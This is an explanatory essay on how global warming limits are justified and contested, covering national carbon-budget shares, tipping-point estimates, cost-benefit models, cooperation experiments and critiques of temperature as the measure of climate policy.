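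### Dividing the budget between countries

The physics treats a tonne from Texas and a tonne from Tamil Nadu alike, so the global budget gives no clue about how much each country may emit. In 2009 the German Advisory Council proposed an answer. It took a budget of 750 billion tonnes for 2010 to 2050, which gave a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, and divided it by population:

national budget = global budget × national population ÷ world population

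The budget could instead be divided in proportion to current emissions. Counting only fossil emissions, every country's share of the 2026 budget for 2°C would then last about 27 years at its present rate. If the budget were divided equally per person, China's share would last about 15 years. China emits 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project, but has about 17% of its people. The United States, with roughly 13% of emissions and 4% of people, would have nine years. India, with about 9% of emissions and 18% of people, would have around 55.

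An earlier start date also changes the result. If equal shares were counted from 1990, the United States would already have emitted about twice its entire allowance.

Dividing the budget in proportion to countries' current emissions is the least disruptive rule, but it rewards the countries that have polluted most. Equal shares per person fit the idea that nobody owns the atmosphere, but they ignore past emissions unless the count starts early. They also ignore the extra heating needed in cold countries and the emissions from making goods for other countries. Measurement can't settle which rule is fair. Governments have never agreed on one, and the Paris Agreement doesn't require them to. Each government can therefore choose the rule that suits it and call its plan consistent with 1.5°C, even though the plans together far exceed the budget.

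Countries also count emissions differently from the scientists who calculate the budget. Many governments credit themselves with the carbon dioxide absorbed by all the forests they manage, including extra growth caused by the additional carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists count that growth as part of the natural uptake the budget already allows for. Forster and colleagues found that land use removed 3.8 billion tonnes a year over the past decade by the governments' method, but added about 5 billion by the scientists' method. If that gap persisted, every country could report net zero while the world was still emitting almost 9 billion tonnes a year by the scientists' method.

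## What justifies one number over another?

Researchers can calculate a carbon budget for 1.7°C as easily as for 1.5°C or 2°C, so being able to calculate one is no reason to prefer any of these targets. Ahead of the Paris conference, Knutti and colleagues objected that no scientific assessment had ever justified or defended 2°C as a safe level of warming, although much of the public believed that scientists had identified it as safe.

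No scientific assessment could have justified 2°C on its own, because how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, as the IPCC had told governments in 2001. Knutti and colleagues accept this. It means that science did not choose 2°C, but it leaves open whether 2°C was a good choice.

People have defended the limits on four main grounds: that they mark a physical threshold where danger begins, that they balance costs and benefits, that the most exposed people have a right to the protection they offer, and that agreeing on some number is useful in itself.

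### Does danger begin at a particular temperature?

A physical threshold would make the choice easy. If the Greenland ice sheet were stable at 1.9°C and doomed at 2.1°C, hardly anyone would need to argue about values. Scientists do expect thresholds of this kind, called tipping points, beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. The trouble is that there are many of them, at different and poorly known temperatures. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in Science in 2022 and gave these estimates, among others:

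| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C |

Three of the best estimates are at 1.5°C, but the ranges are too wide to give the lower target much support. Work from 2025 also lowered some of the estimates. The Global Tipping Points Report of that October put the threshold for coral reefs at about 1.2°C, which the world has already passed. Chris Stokes of Durham University and colleagues argued the same year that 1.5°C is too high for the polar ice sheets, and that a safe level is probably closer to 1°C. Crossing such a threshold commits the world to a change, but the change takes time. Reefs can die within decades, while an ice sheet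 takes centuries or millennia to melt.

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies also changes what the threshold can justify. Suppose an ice sheet's tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3°C. Within that range, each additional tenth of a degree adds five percentage points to the chance of having crossed it, whether warming is at 1.2°C or 2°C. Even if the ice sheet has a sharp threshold, people deciding how much warming to allow face a risk that rises steadily.

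Harm can accelerate without any tipping point. Knutti and colleagues found that, below 4°C, most large-scale physical changes are roughly proportional to warming, but the number of extreme events grows faster. In the projections they cite, very hot days become about six times as common in a world 1°C warmer and more than 20 times as common in one 2°C warmer. The temperature of the hottest days rises steadily, but the number of days above a fixed threshold rises faster, which matters because crops and human bodies often have such thresholds.

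They found clear thresholds in some local systems but little evidence of a single global threshold, and newer research hasn't found one either. The newer evidence supports limiting warming, and it is stronger against 3°C than against 2°C because more of the estimated ranges lie below 3°C, but it doesn't single out 1.5 or 2°C as the limit.

### The economists' optimum

Cost–benefit analysis produces a number. For each level of warming, an economist estimates the cost of climate damage and the cost of limiting warming to that level, then looks for the level with the lowest total. At that point, preventing another tenth of a degree would cost as much as the damage it avoided.

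A toy version shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose warming would reach 4°C without any policy, damage grows with the square of warming (T), and the cost of emission cuts grows with the square of the warming they prevent:

total cost = a × T² + k × (4 − T)²

best temperature = 4k ÷ (a + k)

In a cost-benefit analysis, the best temperature target depends on how the damage from warming compares with the cost of limiting it. In a simple model where warming would reach 4°C without emissions cuts, the damage from T degrees of warming is aT² and the cost of limiting warming to T is k(4 − T)². If k is seven times a, the total is lowest at 3.5°C. Tripling the damage estimate, a, while k stays the same lowers the best temperature to 2.8°C, and reaching 2°C takes a sevenfold increase.

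Nordhaus, whose 1975 remark first suggested a 2°C limit, later spent decades building a detailed model of this kind, called DICE, and abandoned the limit. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, report that the optimum in the 2008 version was about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. Nordhaus told one of them that he had forgotten his part in the 2°C target.

The optimum was so high partly because the model assumed modest damage. A later version, from 2016, put the loss from 3°C of warming at about 2% of world output. The other reason was discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. Economists usually set the discount rate with this formula:

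discount rate = impatience + inequality aversion × growth rate

The discount rate is the sum of two terms. The first, impatience, is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because that person lives later. The second, inequality aversion multiplied by the growth rate, reflects the expectation that people in the future will be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Nordhaus used 1.5% for impatience and 1.45 for inequality aversion. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4.4%, and $100 of damage a century from now counts for about $1.35 today.

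Tol (2007), an economist, wrote in *Europe's long-term climate target* that the EU's 2°C target rested on "rather thin arguments", careless reasoning and selective citation. He added that most studies of dangerous warming recommended no particular target, and that the cost–benefit analyses that did recommend one "unanimously argue for less stringent policy targets".

The charge of careless reasoning is well supported. In 2005 the European Commission claimed, citing IPCC figures, that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger used those figures to calculate that tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. On those numbers the limit should have been far stricter, perhaps 1°C or even 0.5°C. The Commission had shown that a 2°C limit was better than no limit, but not that it was the best limit.

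The unanimity didn't last. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the DICE model and found that the UN targets could be optimal. *How Climate Economics supports the Paris agreement temperature targets* (Mohlin 2020) describes the changes. Mohlin was writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group advised by Thomas Sterner, one of Hänsel's co-authors. Hänsel's team replaced Nordhaus's damage estimate with one from a review of published studies, in which 3°C of warming costs nearly 7% of output. For the discount rate, they used experts' answers to a survey. The median expert chose 0.5% for impatience and 1 for inequality aversion, which gives a rate of 2.5% with the same 2% growth. The $100 of damage in a century then counts for about $8.50, over six times as much as before.

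Hänsel and colleagues also corrected the model's treatment of the carbon cycle, assumed deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases, and allowed people to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale after 2050. With all the changes included, about three quarters of the experts' views led to an optimum within 2°C, and about a third to one within 1.5°C. The median carbon price for 2020 was around $100 a ton, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. The price in the original model was $39.

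So cost–benefit analysis no longer counts against 2°C, but it doesn't establish it either. A quarter of the experts held views that still justified more warming than 2°C. They differed from the rest over how much people should care about their descendants, which no measurement of the climate can settle. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) put similar questions to philosophers. As a group, the philosophers supported a discount rate of 2%, much as economists do, and their views led to paths in line with the UN targets, but the agreement hid large differences over the ethics.

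Estimates of damage have since spread further apart. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C of warming at 3.1% of world output in their 2024 update of DICE, which lowered the model's optimum to a little over 2.5°C. The same year, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in a working paper that 1°C of warming reduces output by 12%, more than ten times the DICE figure per degree. A third 2024 estimate, by researchers in Potsdam, projected a 19% loss of income by mid-century and attracted wide attention. Critics then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had inflated the results, and Nature retracted the paper in December 2025.

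Because damage is so uncertain, an optimum calculated to the nearest half degree is not very useful. Cost–benefit analysis can still expose bad arguments and show which assumptions a given limit requires. Tol writes in *Europe's Climate Target for 2050* that it should inform policy but not dictate it.

### What do governments owe the people worst placed?

Tuvalu's economy produces roughly $60 million a year, less than a millionth of world output. If the sea destroyed all of it, a global cost–benefit analysis would barely change. Defenders of a rights-based limit think this shows what is wrong with adding up costs and benefits across the world. A factory may not poison a village's well just because its profits exceed the villagers' incomes, and by the same reasoning, the gains from burning coal in one country can't justify making another uninhabitable.

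In the philosopher Simon Caney's general version of the argument, human rights to life, health and subsistence set a minimum below which nobody may push anyone else, however much others would benefit. Climate change threatens all three rights. This is close to what the island states argued in Paris. The argument also fits the evidence about local thresholds better than a global average does. An atoll may well have a point beyond which people can no longer live there, even if the planet has no such point.

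Applied strictly, though, the argument rules out 1.5°C as well. Warming has killed people and destroyed homes at well under 1.5°C, so a right not to suffer such harm would require a limit below today's temperature. Knutti and colleagues write that if governments average the risk across the world, they accept that about half of its people will live dangerously, but if they insist on protecting everyone, the world has probably already passed the safe limit.

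Poor people may also have rights that count against the limit. Jaeger and Jaeger, who are sympathetic to the 2°C limit, see a serious question about whether it could make escaping mass poverty harder for developing countries. A family without electricity has a claim to subsistence too. The usual answer is that rich countries should pay for the transition. That is a good answer in principle, but it means the limit is fair only if they do pay.

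A more defensible version is that governments should choose the lowest limit they can meet without violating equally basic rights. That is a reason to prefer 1.5°C to 2°C whenever both are possible. The lowest such limit depends on technology and on who pays, so this principle can't fix a number permanently.

### A number everyone can find

Jaeger and Jaeger doubted that either the risk of catastrophe or cost–benefit analysis could justify 2°C. Among the possible catastrophes they examined, changes in Atlantic currents suggested a limit above 2°C, while sea-level rise suggested one below it. They instead defended the target as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too.

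In their example, a dozen strangers from around the world are flown to Paris and will each receive a million dollars if they all meet at noon on Sunday. They can't communicate beforehand. Most would probably go to the Eiffel Tower. It needn't be the best meeting place, and proving that another spot was slightly more convenient wouldn't help them meet.

No precise safety threshold separates a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour from one of 47 or 53. A town picks a round number, applies it to everyone and changes it later if necessary. Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2°C could work the same way in climate policy. They conceded that another number, such as 2° Fahrenheit (about 1.1°C), might have worked as well, and that governments might redefine the limit after a few decades of experience.

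The focal-point argument is the only one of the four that the target's muddled history doesn't weaken, because a number can serve as a focal point even if it began as an aside in a paper about energy costs.

They were less successful at predicting which number would stand out. They called 2 "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5", but within about a decade governments, companies and campaigners had mostly turned to 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement includes both numbers, which also weakens the argument somewhat, because a focal point helps people coordinate only if they expect each other to choose it.

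A deeper problem with the comparison is that the strangers in Paris all want the same thing, so none of them gains by staying in the hotel while the others go to the tower. A government, however, can gain by letting other countries cut emissions while it keeps burning coal. Jaeger and Jaeger acknowledge that the 2°C target doesn't specify individual actions as a speed limit does. Whether a shared number is enough therefore depends on what each country stands to gain by cheating.

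### Ten players and a pile of poker chips

Economists have studied that question in the laboratory. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate. Each student received €31 and could spend €11 of it on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15.

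Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contribution, neither of which was binding. They then privately decided how many chips to buy.

In one version of the game, every player knew that the group needed to buy 150 chips. If each player buys 15, each goes home with €32.50. If one player buys none while the others buy 15, the group fails and that player gets €22.75, so a player loses money by cheating. If nobody buys any, each gets €16. Countries faced a similar problem in Paris, because everyone prefers the same outcome and only needs to trust the others to aim for it.

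In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold afterwards, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The group does best by buying 200 chips, which guarantees success and leaves each player with €30. But if one player buys none while the others buy 20 each, the group still has an 80% chance of success, and that player can expect €37. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by cheating, but all do worse if everyone cheats.

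When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player had broken a pledge. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold did. Players in those groups proposed more on average, 166 chips instead of 152, and pledged about 158 between them, but then bought 77.

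Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. When it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. It also earns the buyer €0.05. Buying a €1 chip is therefore worthwhile only if:

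15 ÷ width + 0.05 ≥ 1, or width ≤ 15.8 chips

Cooperation should collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips, and it did:

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row fell a little short and still had at least a 30% chance of success.

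Uncertainty about the threshold has a milder effect in games with repeated rounds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

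Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and their chance of success was 61%. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement could be luck. Another $2 from each player would typically have guaranteed these groups success, but only a fifth of the groups paid enough.

### From students to states

Like the students in the games who faced an uncertain threshold, governments have set a collective goal, pledged less than it requires and often delivered less than they pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that the fear of dangerous warming can't hold an agreement together while nobody knows where the danger begins. When the threshold is known, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

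These results bear only indirectly on Jaeger and Jaeger's argument, because no group had a famous round number to aim for while the true threshold stayed hidden. But the players with an uncertain threshold could exchange proposals and pledges. Their pledges fell well short of the 200 chips that would have made the group safe, but were about twice what they went on to buy. The players had more trouble keeping to a goal than agreeing on one. A focal point helps people agree, but it would have done little to change the €37 that a cheat could expect.

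Even the students who succeeded had an advantage that governments lack under the Paris Agreement. Dividing 150 chips among ten identical players gives 15 each, and over half of them bought exactly that many. Governments have agreed on a temperature limit but not on how to divide the effort, so they have no focal point for each country's share, where they most need one.

Other differences make the comparison less gloomy. A few of the world's roughly 200 countries produce most of the emissions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that if the world can't avoid a threshold without China and the United States, each has a selfish reason to act once it is confident that enough others will. Governments also meet every year and can respond to what others have done. Unlike the poker chips, clean energy brings its own benefits, such as better air.

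The dividing line of 16 chips also depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the same formula would have put the line at about 158 chips, and cooperation could have survived even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Cheaper chips would have helped as well. Nobody knows the real equivalents of these figures, so the games can't show that cooperation on the climate must fail. But they give good reason to think that uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation much harder, and that cheaper clean technology makes it easier.

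An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the damage was purely gradual. Talk of a dangerous threshold may therefore have led governments to do somewhat more than they would have otherwise, even though scientists can't locate it.

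Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that governments enforce agreements themselves instead of relying on fear of the climate. Their model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which made joining in each country's interest as long as enough others had joined. The restrictions worked without anyone having to know how thin the ozone layer could safely become.

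## What does global average temperature leave out?

People who argue for one limit over another mostly take for granted that temperature is the right thing to limit. Some critics disagree. They accept that people are warming the planet but think its average temperature is a poor proxy for what people care about. Some physical changes don't track it, people's losses depend on much besides the weather, and an average doesn't show who suffers or who pays.

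### Same temperature, different planet

Ocean acidity is the clearest physical effect that global average temperature leaves out. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish, and it would do so even if it didn't warm the air. Methane warms the planet but has almost no effect on acidity. The amount of carbon dioxide that can be emitted while keeping warming to 1.5°C can vary by about 200 billion tonnes either way, depending on how much methane and other emissions are cut. Warming could therefore stop at 1.5°C in two scenarios whose carbon dioxide emissions differ by 400 billion tonnes, more than nine years' worth at the current rate. The ocean would be more acidic in the scenario with higher carbon dioxide emissions.

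Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist at the Potsdam climate institute and otherwise a firm defender of the 2°C limit, concedes this exception in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014). He points out that the German Advisory Council proposed a separate limit for the ocean: the average pH of surface water should fall by no more than 0.2. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, even that drop would raise acidity by nearly 60%.

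Global average temperature also leaves out how fast the world is warming. Starting from 1.37°C in 2025, a world that reaches 2°C in 2050 warms by 0.25°C per decade, while one that reaches it in 2100 warms by 0.08°C per decade. Only the slower one stays within the limit of 0.1°C per decade that the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases proposed in 1987. A reading of 2°C also doesn't show how much more heat the deep ocean has yet to absorb, and so how much further the sea will rise.

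Global average temperature only partly captures changes in rainfall. In *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* (Pidcock, 2014), Gabi Hegerl of the University of Edinburgh says that temperature drives much of the change in rainfall, and that Arctic warming closely follows the global average. But winds and ocean currents also affect how much rain a region gets, and Rahmstorf acknowledges that changes in them are very hard to predict. The same region could therefore get either more rain or less at 2°C of global warming.

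### Half the deaths at the same warming

The harm a heatwave does depends on who experiences it. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates (2025) asks whether people can still afford food when drought kills their crops, and whether the local clinic can treat everyone when a flood spreads disease. Nobody can answer those questions from the global average temperature. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, funds both clean energy companies and health programmes in poor countries.

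He cites a thought experiment from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which compared projected deaths from climate change with and without the economic growth that forecasters expect in poor countries this century. Counting the growth cut the projected deaths by more than half for the same amount of warming.

Current policies lead to roughly 2.7°C of warming by 2100, according to *On the Gates climate memo*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink. If deaths rise in proportion to warming, halving the deaths expected at 2.7°C through emissions cuts alone would mean limiting warming to 1.35°C, about today's level. If deaths rise with the square of warming, it would mean limiting warming to 1.9°C. Either way, growth prevents as many deaths as a very large cut in warming.

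Gates infers that faster growth would save even more people. That is plausible, but the thought experiment didn't test it. It assumed growth that forecasters already expect, so the result doesn't measure how many deaths an extra dollar of aid would prevent. Growth also tends to raise energy use, and therefore emissions, until clean energy is cheap everywhere.

The planet warmed by about a degree over the past century, yet Gates reports that direct deaths from natural disasters fell by 90% in that time, to between 40,000 and 50,000 a year. He attributes the decline mostly to better warnings and sturdier buildings.

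Global average temperature also doesn't show where the harm falls, and neither does a global total of costs, as with Tuvalu. The 30 countries that score lowest on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, are home to one in eight of the world's people but produce only about a third of 1% of its economic output.

Global average temperature also leaves out who pays, since two policies could lead to the same temperature but divide the cost quite differently. Rich countries could buy clean technology while it is still expensive, as Hausfather recommends, so that it is cheap by the time poorer countries need it. Or they could press development banks to stop lending for fossil fuel projects. Gates argues that this pressure has hardly affected global emissions but has made it harder for poor countries to borrow for power plants that would supply homes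 and clinics.

### Victor and Kennel's "vital signs"

In October 2014, fourteen months before the Paris conference, David Victor and Charles Kennel of the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known attack on the temperature goal, a comment in Nature titled "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal". Victor was a professor of international relations who had helped write the IPCC's then-latest report on cutting emissions, and Kennel had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography.

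They thought 2°C was effectively unachievable, and that pursuing it let politicians "pretend that they are organizing for action", as quoted in UC San Diego's *Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal*, and let governments neglect the need to adapt. They also objected that the goal did not specify what action to take. Kennel said diplomats who negotiate over a temperature "do not know what they are signing up to".

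"Ditch the 2 °C warming goal", a 2014 comment in Nature, also objected to using average surface temperature as the measure of climate change. Surface temperature had hardly risen since 1998, and opponents of climate policy were using this to argue that the projections were wrong. Meanwhile, the Arctic was warming fast and the ocean was taking up 93% of the excess heat.

Victor and Kennel wanted governments to track several measures of the planet's health, much as a doctor checks blood pressure, heart rate and weight as well as temperature. Their candidates included greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat content, temperatures in the far north and an index of extreme events. These indicators would not be ready for the Paris conference, so Victor and Kennel asked governments to agree there on how to design them. Kennel admitted to KPBS (2014), a San Diego broadcaster, that the public would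 find ocean heat less intuitive than temperature and that sceptics would accuse scientists of moving the goalposts.

### The defence of a single number

None of the climate scientists in Pidcock's article backed the proposal. Thomas Stocker, who had co-chaired part of the IPCC's latest assessment, agreed that 2°C was oversimplified but said that dropping it for something undefined would be irresponsible. Reto Knutti, who would soon publish his own critique of the target, still valued it as a focal point and thought a debate over many indicators was a sure way to cause delay.

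Rahmstorf gave the fullest reply. He argued that it was illogical to rely on the recent pause in warming, because natural variability changes the yearly average by only about 0.1°C, which is small compared with a 2°C limit. The pause ended soon afterwards.

He also defended the use of temperature rather than greenhouse gas concentrations. He argued that governments need one indicator that covers many risks, and that temperature is closely linked both to the heat that greenhouse gases trap and to most of the damage. A concentration is less directly linked to the damage, and governments might have to renegotiate it whenever estimates of climate sensitivity changed, much as Europe had already replaced its 550 parts per million with lower figures.

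On feasibility, Rahmstorf cited the IPCC's median estimate that staying below 2°C would reduce economic growth by 0.06 percentage points a year. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year would instead grow by 1.94% and be about 6% smaller after a century. He accepted that pessimism about politicians might be justified, but said it was a political opinion, not a physical or economic limit.

In *UN climate change talks*, Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer of Climate Analytics answered the charge that the 2°C limit offered no practical guidance by pointing out that scientists had calculated the gap between national plans and the limit every year since 2010. They added that limits on sea level and acidity would require deeper emissions cuts. They also turned the medical comparison around, asking what doctor would refuse to treat a patient with a temperature above 40°C because nobody could measure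 the patient's blood pressure.

Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thought the argument was a distraction, and on Twitter he compared it to arguing about where to park while driving in completely the wrong direction. He told VICE News that scientists were already monitoring the other indicators, and that people had to do the same things whether they preferred parts per million, degrees or millimetres of sea level.

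### Victor's rejoinder

Victor replied in a blog post for The New York Times (2014) that no complex policy relies on a single indicator. He wrote that central bankers look at many indicators when they set interest rates, as did the governments that pursued the UN's Millennium Development Goals. He denied wanting to sabotage the Paris climate talks. He expected governments to bargain there over emissions and money as planned, and also to start work on better goals.

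Victor was most persuasive on cost. The 0.06 figure came from only 14 model runs, which made the usual assumption of almost immediate emissions cuts everywhere and also assumed that every technology would be available. Under less ideal assumptions, the cost could triple or more, and many models couldn't meet the limit. The runs also relied heavily on power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide, and he said none existed.

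Their underlying disagreement was about how goals work. Rahmstorf started from the damage people want to avoid and worked back to emissions, while Victor started from the people who have to act. Drawing on the Millennium Development Goals, Victor argued that indicators change behaviour when they respond within a few years to what governments and firms do. Those goals had, for example, committed governments to halving extreme poverty rather than ending it. In an email he posted online, he compared climate goals to a menu from which governments had pretended to order 2°C while no meal arrived. He guessed that 2.5 or even 3°C might be the best they could manage.

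By that standard, ocean heat was a strange choice. Rahmstorf (2014) noted in *Ocean heat storage* that ocean heat will keep rising for at least a thousand years after emissions reach zero. The ocean had gained about 2.5 × 10²³ joules since 1970, enough to warm it by less than 0.05°C if spread evenly, so a tiny instrument error could obscure the warming. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because people and most marine life experience warming at the surface. Victor and Kennel replied in the comments that ocean heat would be only one of several indicators, and that its slow response made it useful for measuring the risk to future generations. They suggested tracking its rate of change, perhaps only in shallower water. Rahmstorf then plotted the yearly heat uptake of the top 700 metres and found it very noisy.

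Rahmstorf argued more convincingly about ocean heat, but his replies barely addressed Victor's question about what makes governments act. Neither side properly tested whether the 2°C goal had caused inaction. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey thought it hadn't. His *The Case for the 2 C Warming Limit* attributes inaction to resistance from companies and countries that stood to lose trillions of dollars in fossil fuel assets, and recommends using the limit to expose politicians who only pretend to act. He welcomed the vital signs as a supplement to the limit.

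In Paris, governments kept the temperature goal and let each country write its own plan, which was close to the "bottom up" system Victor had welcomed. Hausfather reports that projected warming for 2100 has since fallen from about 3.5°C to about 2.7°C. That is considerable progress, but Victor's doubts about 2°C have held up fairly well.

### Hulme's case against "climatism"

Mike Hulme, the Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the study of the burning embers, has a broader objection. In 2011 he coined the term "climate reductionism" for the habit of predicting the human future from climate models, as though climate alone would determine it. In his 2023 book, *Climate Change Isn't Everything*, he argues that this habit has spread to present-day politics. In an extract, he describes an ideology he calls "climatism", which subordinates every other political aim to reaching net zero by a fixed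 date.

He argues that the reasoning goes wrong in two steps. First, people start to blame every hurricane on fossil fuel companies or frequent flyers, and forget that hurricanes also occur naturally. Then they concentrate on stopping climate change and fail to ask why similar storms do such different damage in different places. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, he argues, the urgent questions were about race, flood defences and urban planning rather than burning carbon. He insists that human-caused warming is real and that cutting emissions is worthwhile.

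The Katrina example is a good one, since stronger levees would have saved many of the people who drowned, with or without climate change. But "climatism" seems exaggerated as a description of how the world is governed. If governments put net zero above everything else, carbon dioxide emissions would not be at a record high. Hulme's case is stronger as a criticism of how some people talk about climate. The India Forum's *We Need to Talk About Climatism* (2024), a review of the book, opens with Hindi news headlines, including one about the Earth turning into a fireball.

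Global temperature matters to Hulme's argument because it made a single aim for climate policy possible. *When Temperature Became Global*, a preview of a book he is writing with Sarah Dry, compares the measure's importance to that of gross domestic product (GDP), even though nobody can experience a global temperature. Hulme thinks its rise to prominence wasn't inevitable and that other measures might complement it. He would rather judge policy by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a longer list that succeeded the Millennium Development Goals.

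### Gates's memo and its critics

In a memo published on 28 October 2025 for the delegates about to meet in Belém, Gates urged governments to judge success by human welfare more than by temperature. He argues that climate change will hurt the poor more than anyone else, but that poverty and disease will hurt them more than climate change will. Heat kills about 500,000 people a year, while malaria, tuberculosis and the other main health problems of poverty kill about 8 million. Two days after the memo appeared, Hulme (2025) fully agreed with it in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*.

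The memo is largely about scarce money. Rich countries were cutting aid, and Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, expected to have 25% less money over the next five years. Gavi has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, a little over $1,000 for each life. Gates wants every climate project to be judged by a similar calculation. He still supports cutting emissions, and writes that every tenth of a degree of avoided warming is hugely beneficial.

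One of his examples is a low-income country that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, after which harvests collapsed and food prices soared. This is presumably Sri Lanka in 2021, where the government also cited public health and the cost of imports, so the example is weaker than it looks.

Many climate scientists liked Bill Gates's aim but not his argument for it. Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy, told Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025) that most of the content was really great but she would have framed it very differently. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), a panel discussion, she objected that Gates treats climate change as the last bucket in a row, after poverty, hunger and disease. She sees it as a hole in all the other buckets, and the people it harms most have done the least to cause it. She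 and others also complained that Gates had argued against a claim scientists don't make, that warming will wipe out humanity.

Hausfather objects that most clean energy spending doesn't compete with health aid. The world spent over $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, nearly all of it in middle- and high-income countries that were building their own power systems and buying electric cars. If those countries spent less on clean energy, they would be unlikely to send the savings to malaria clinics. He largely sides with Gates on the poorest countries, where money for climate and for health does compete. There, he would put adaptation first and reconsider limits on finance for natural gas.

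He also thought Gates worried too little about the risk that the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Emissions that should lead to 2.7°C of warming could then lead to 3.7°C or more. Daniel Swain, another of the panellists, warned in Gizmodo that even 2 to 3°C could undo gains in development. That would weaken Gates's case, because his comparison of deaths assumes that poor countries keep getting richer as the world warms.

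Michael Mann (2025), in *You can't reboot the planet if you crash it*, was harsher, and accused Gates of seeing a technological fix for every problem. Kim Cobb of Brown University pointed to the direct harm fossil fuels do to health. Air pollution from burning them kills millions of people a year, which the memo barely mentions, although it would have been one of Gates's best arguments. The particles in dirty air cool the planet slightly, so a country that cleans its air saves lives but slightly raises the global temperature. This clear gain in welfare counts as a small step backwards if temperature is the only measure.

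### What could take its place?

The proposals differ in how well people can measure them, how directly they lead to action and how easily governments could agree on them. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Measurability | Link to action | Ease of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit | Good, but slow to confirm | Indirect, through carbon budgets | Governments have agreed |
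| Vital signs | Good for concentrations, poor for extremes | Varies from sign to sign | Hard, with several limits to settle |
| Planetary boundaries | Uneven | Weak until countries divide them up | Very hard |
| Welfare measures | Good, but climate's part is hard to isolate | Strong for aid, weak for emissions | Easy in principle, hard over money |
| Sector targets | Good | Strong | Probably easier, one industry at a time |

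Replacing temperature with a set of vital signs would mean losing the one figure that most people recognise and that scientists can convert into a carbon budget. Governments could also point to whichever sign looked best that year. CEOS, an international committee of space agencies, says that vital signs should be hard to misinterpret "either by accident or intent", which is difficult to achieve with a whole set of them. The difficulty mostly disappears if nobody has to negotiate the signs. *World scientists’ warning of a climate emergency*, for example, calls surface temperature alone inadequate and charts 40 years of other indicators to inform the public.

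Planetary boundaries are limits on several kinds of environmental change, including ocean acidification and the loss of species. *Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) singles out climate change and the integrity of the living world as the two core boundaries, and sets regional limits for some of the others. Together, the boundaries cover much of what temperature leaves out about the physical state of the planet. They also answer Michael Oppenheimer's question about what the measure of human well-being in Gates's memo does for the natural world. But to use them as targets, governments would have to negotiate over farming, water and wildlife as well as energy, and Victor doubted that anyone could compare such different limits. The boundaries describe the state of the planet, so they are no better than temperature at showing whether its people are poor or sick.

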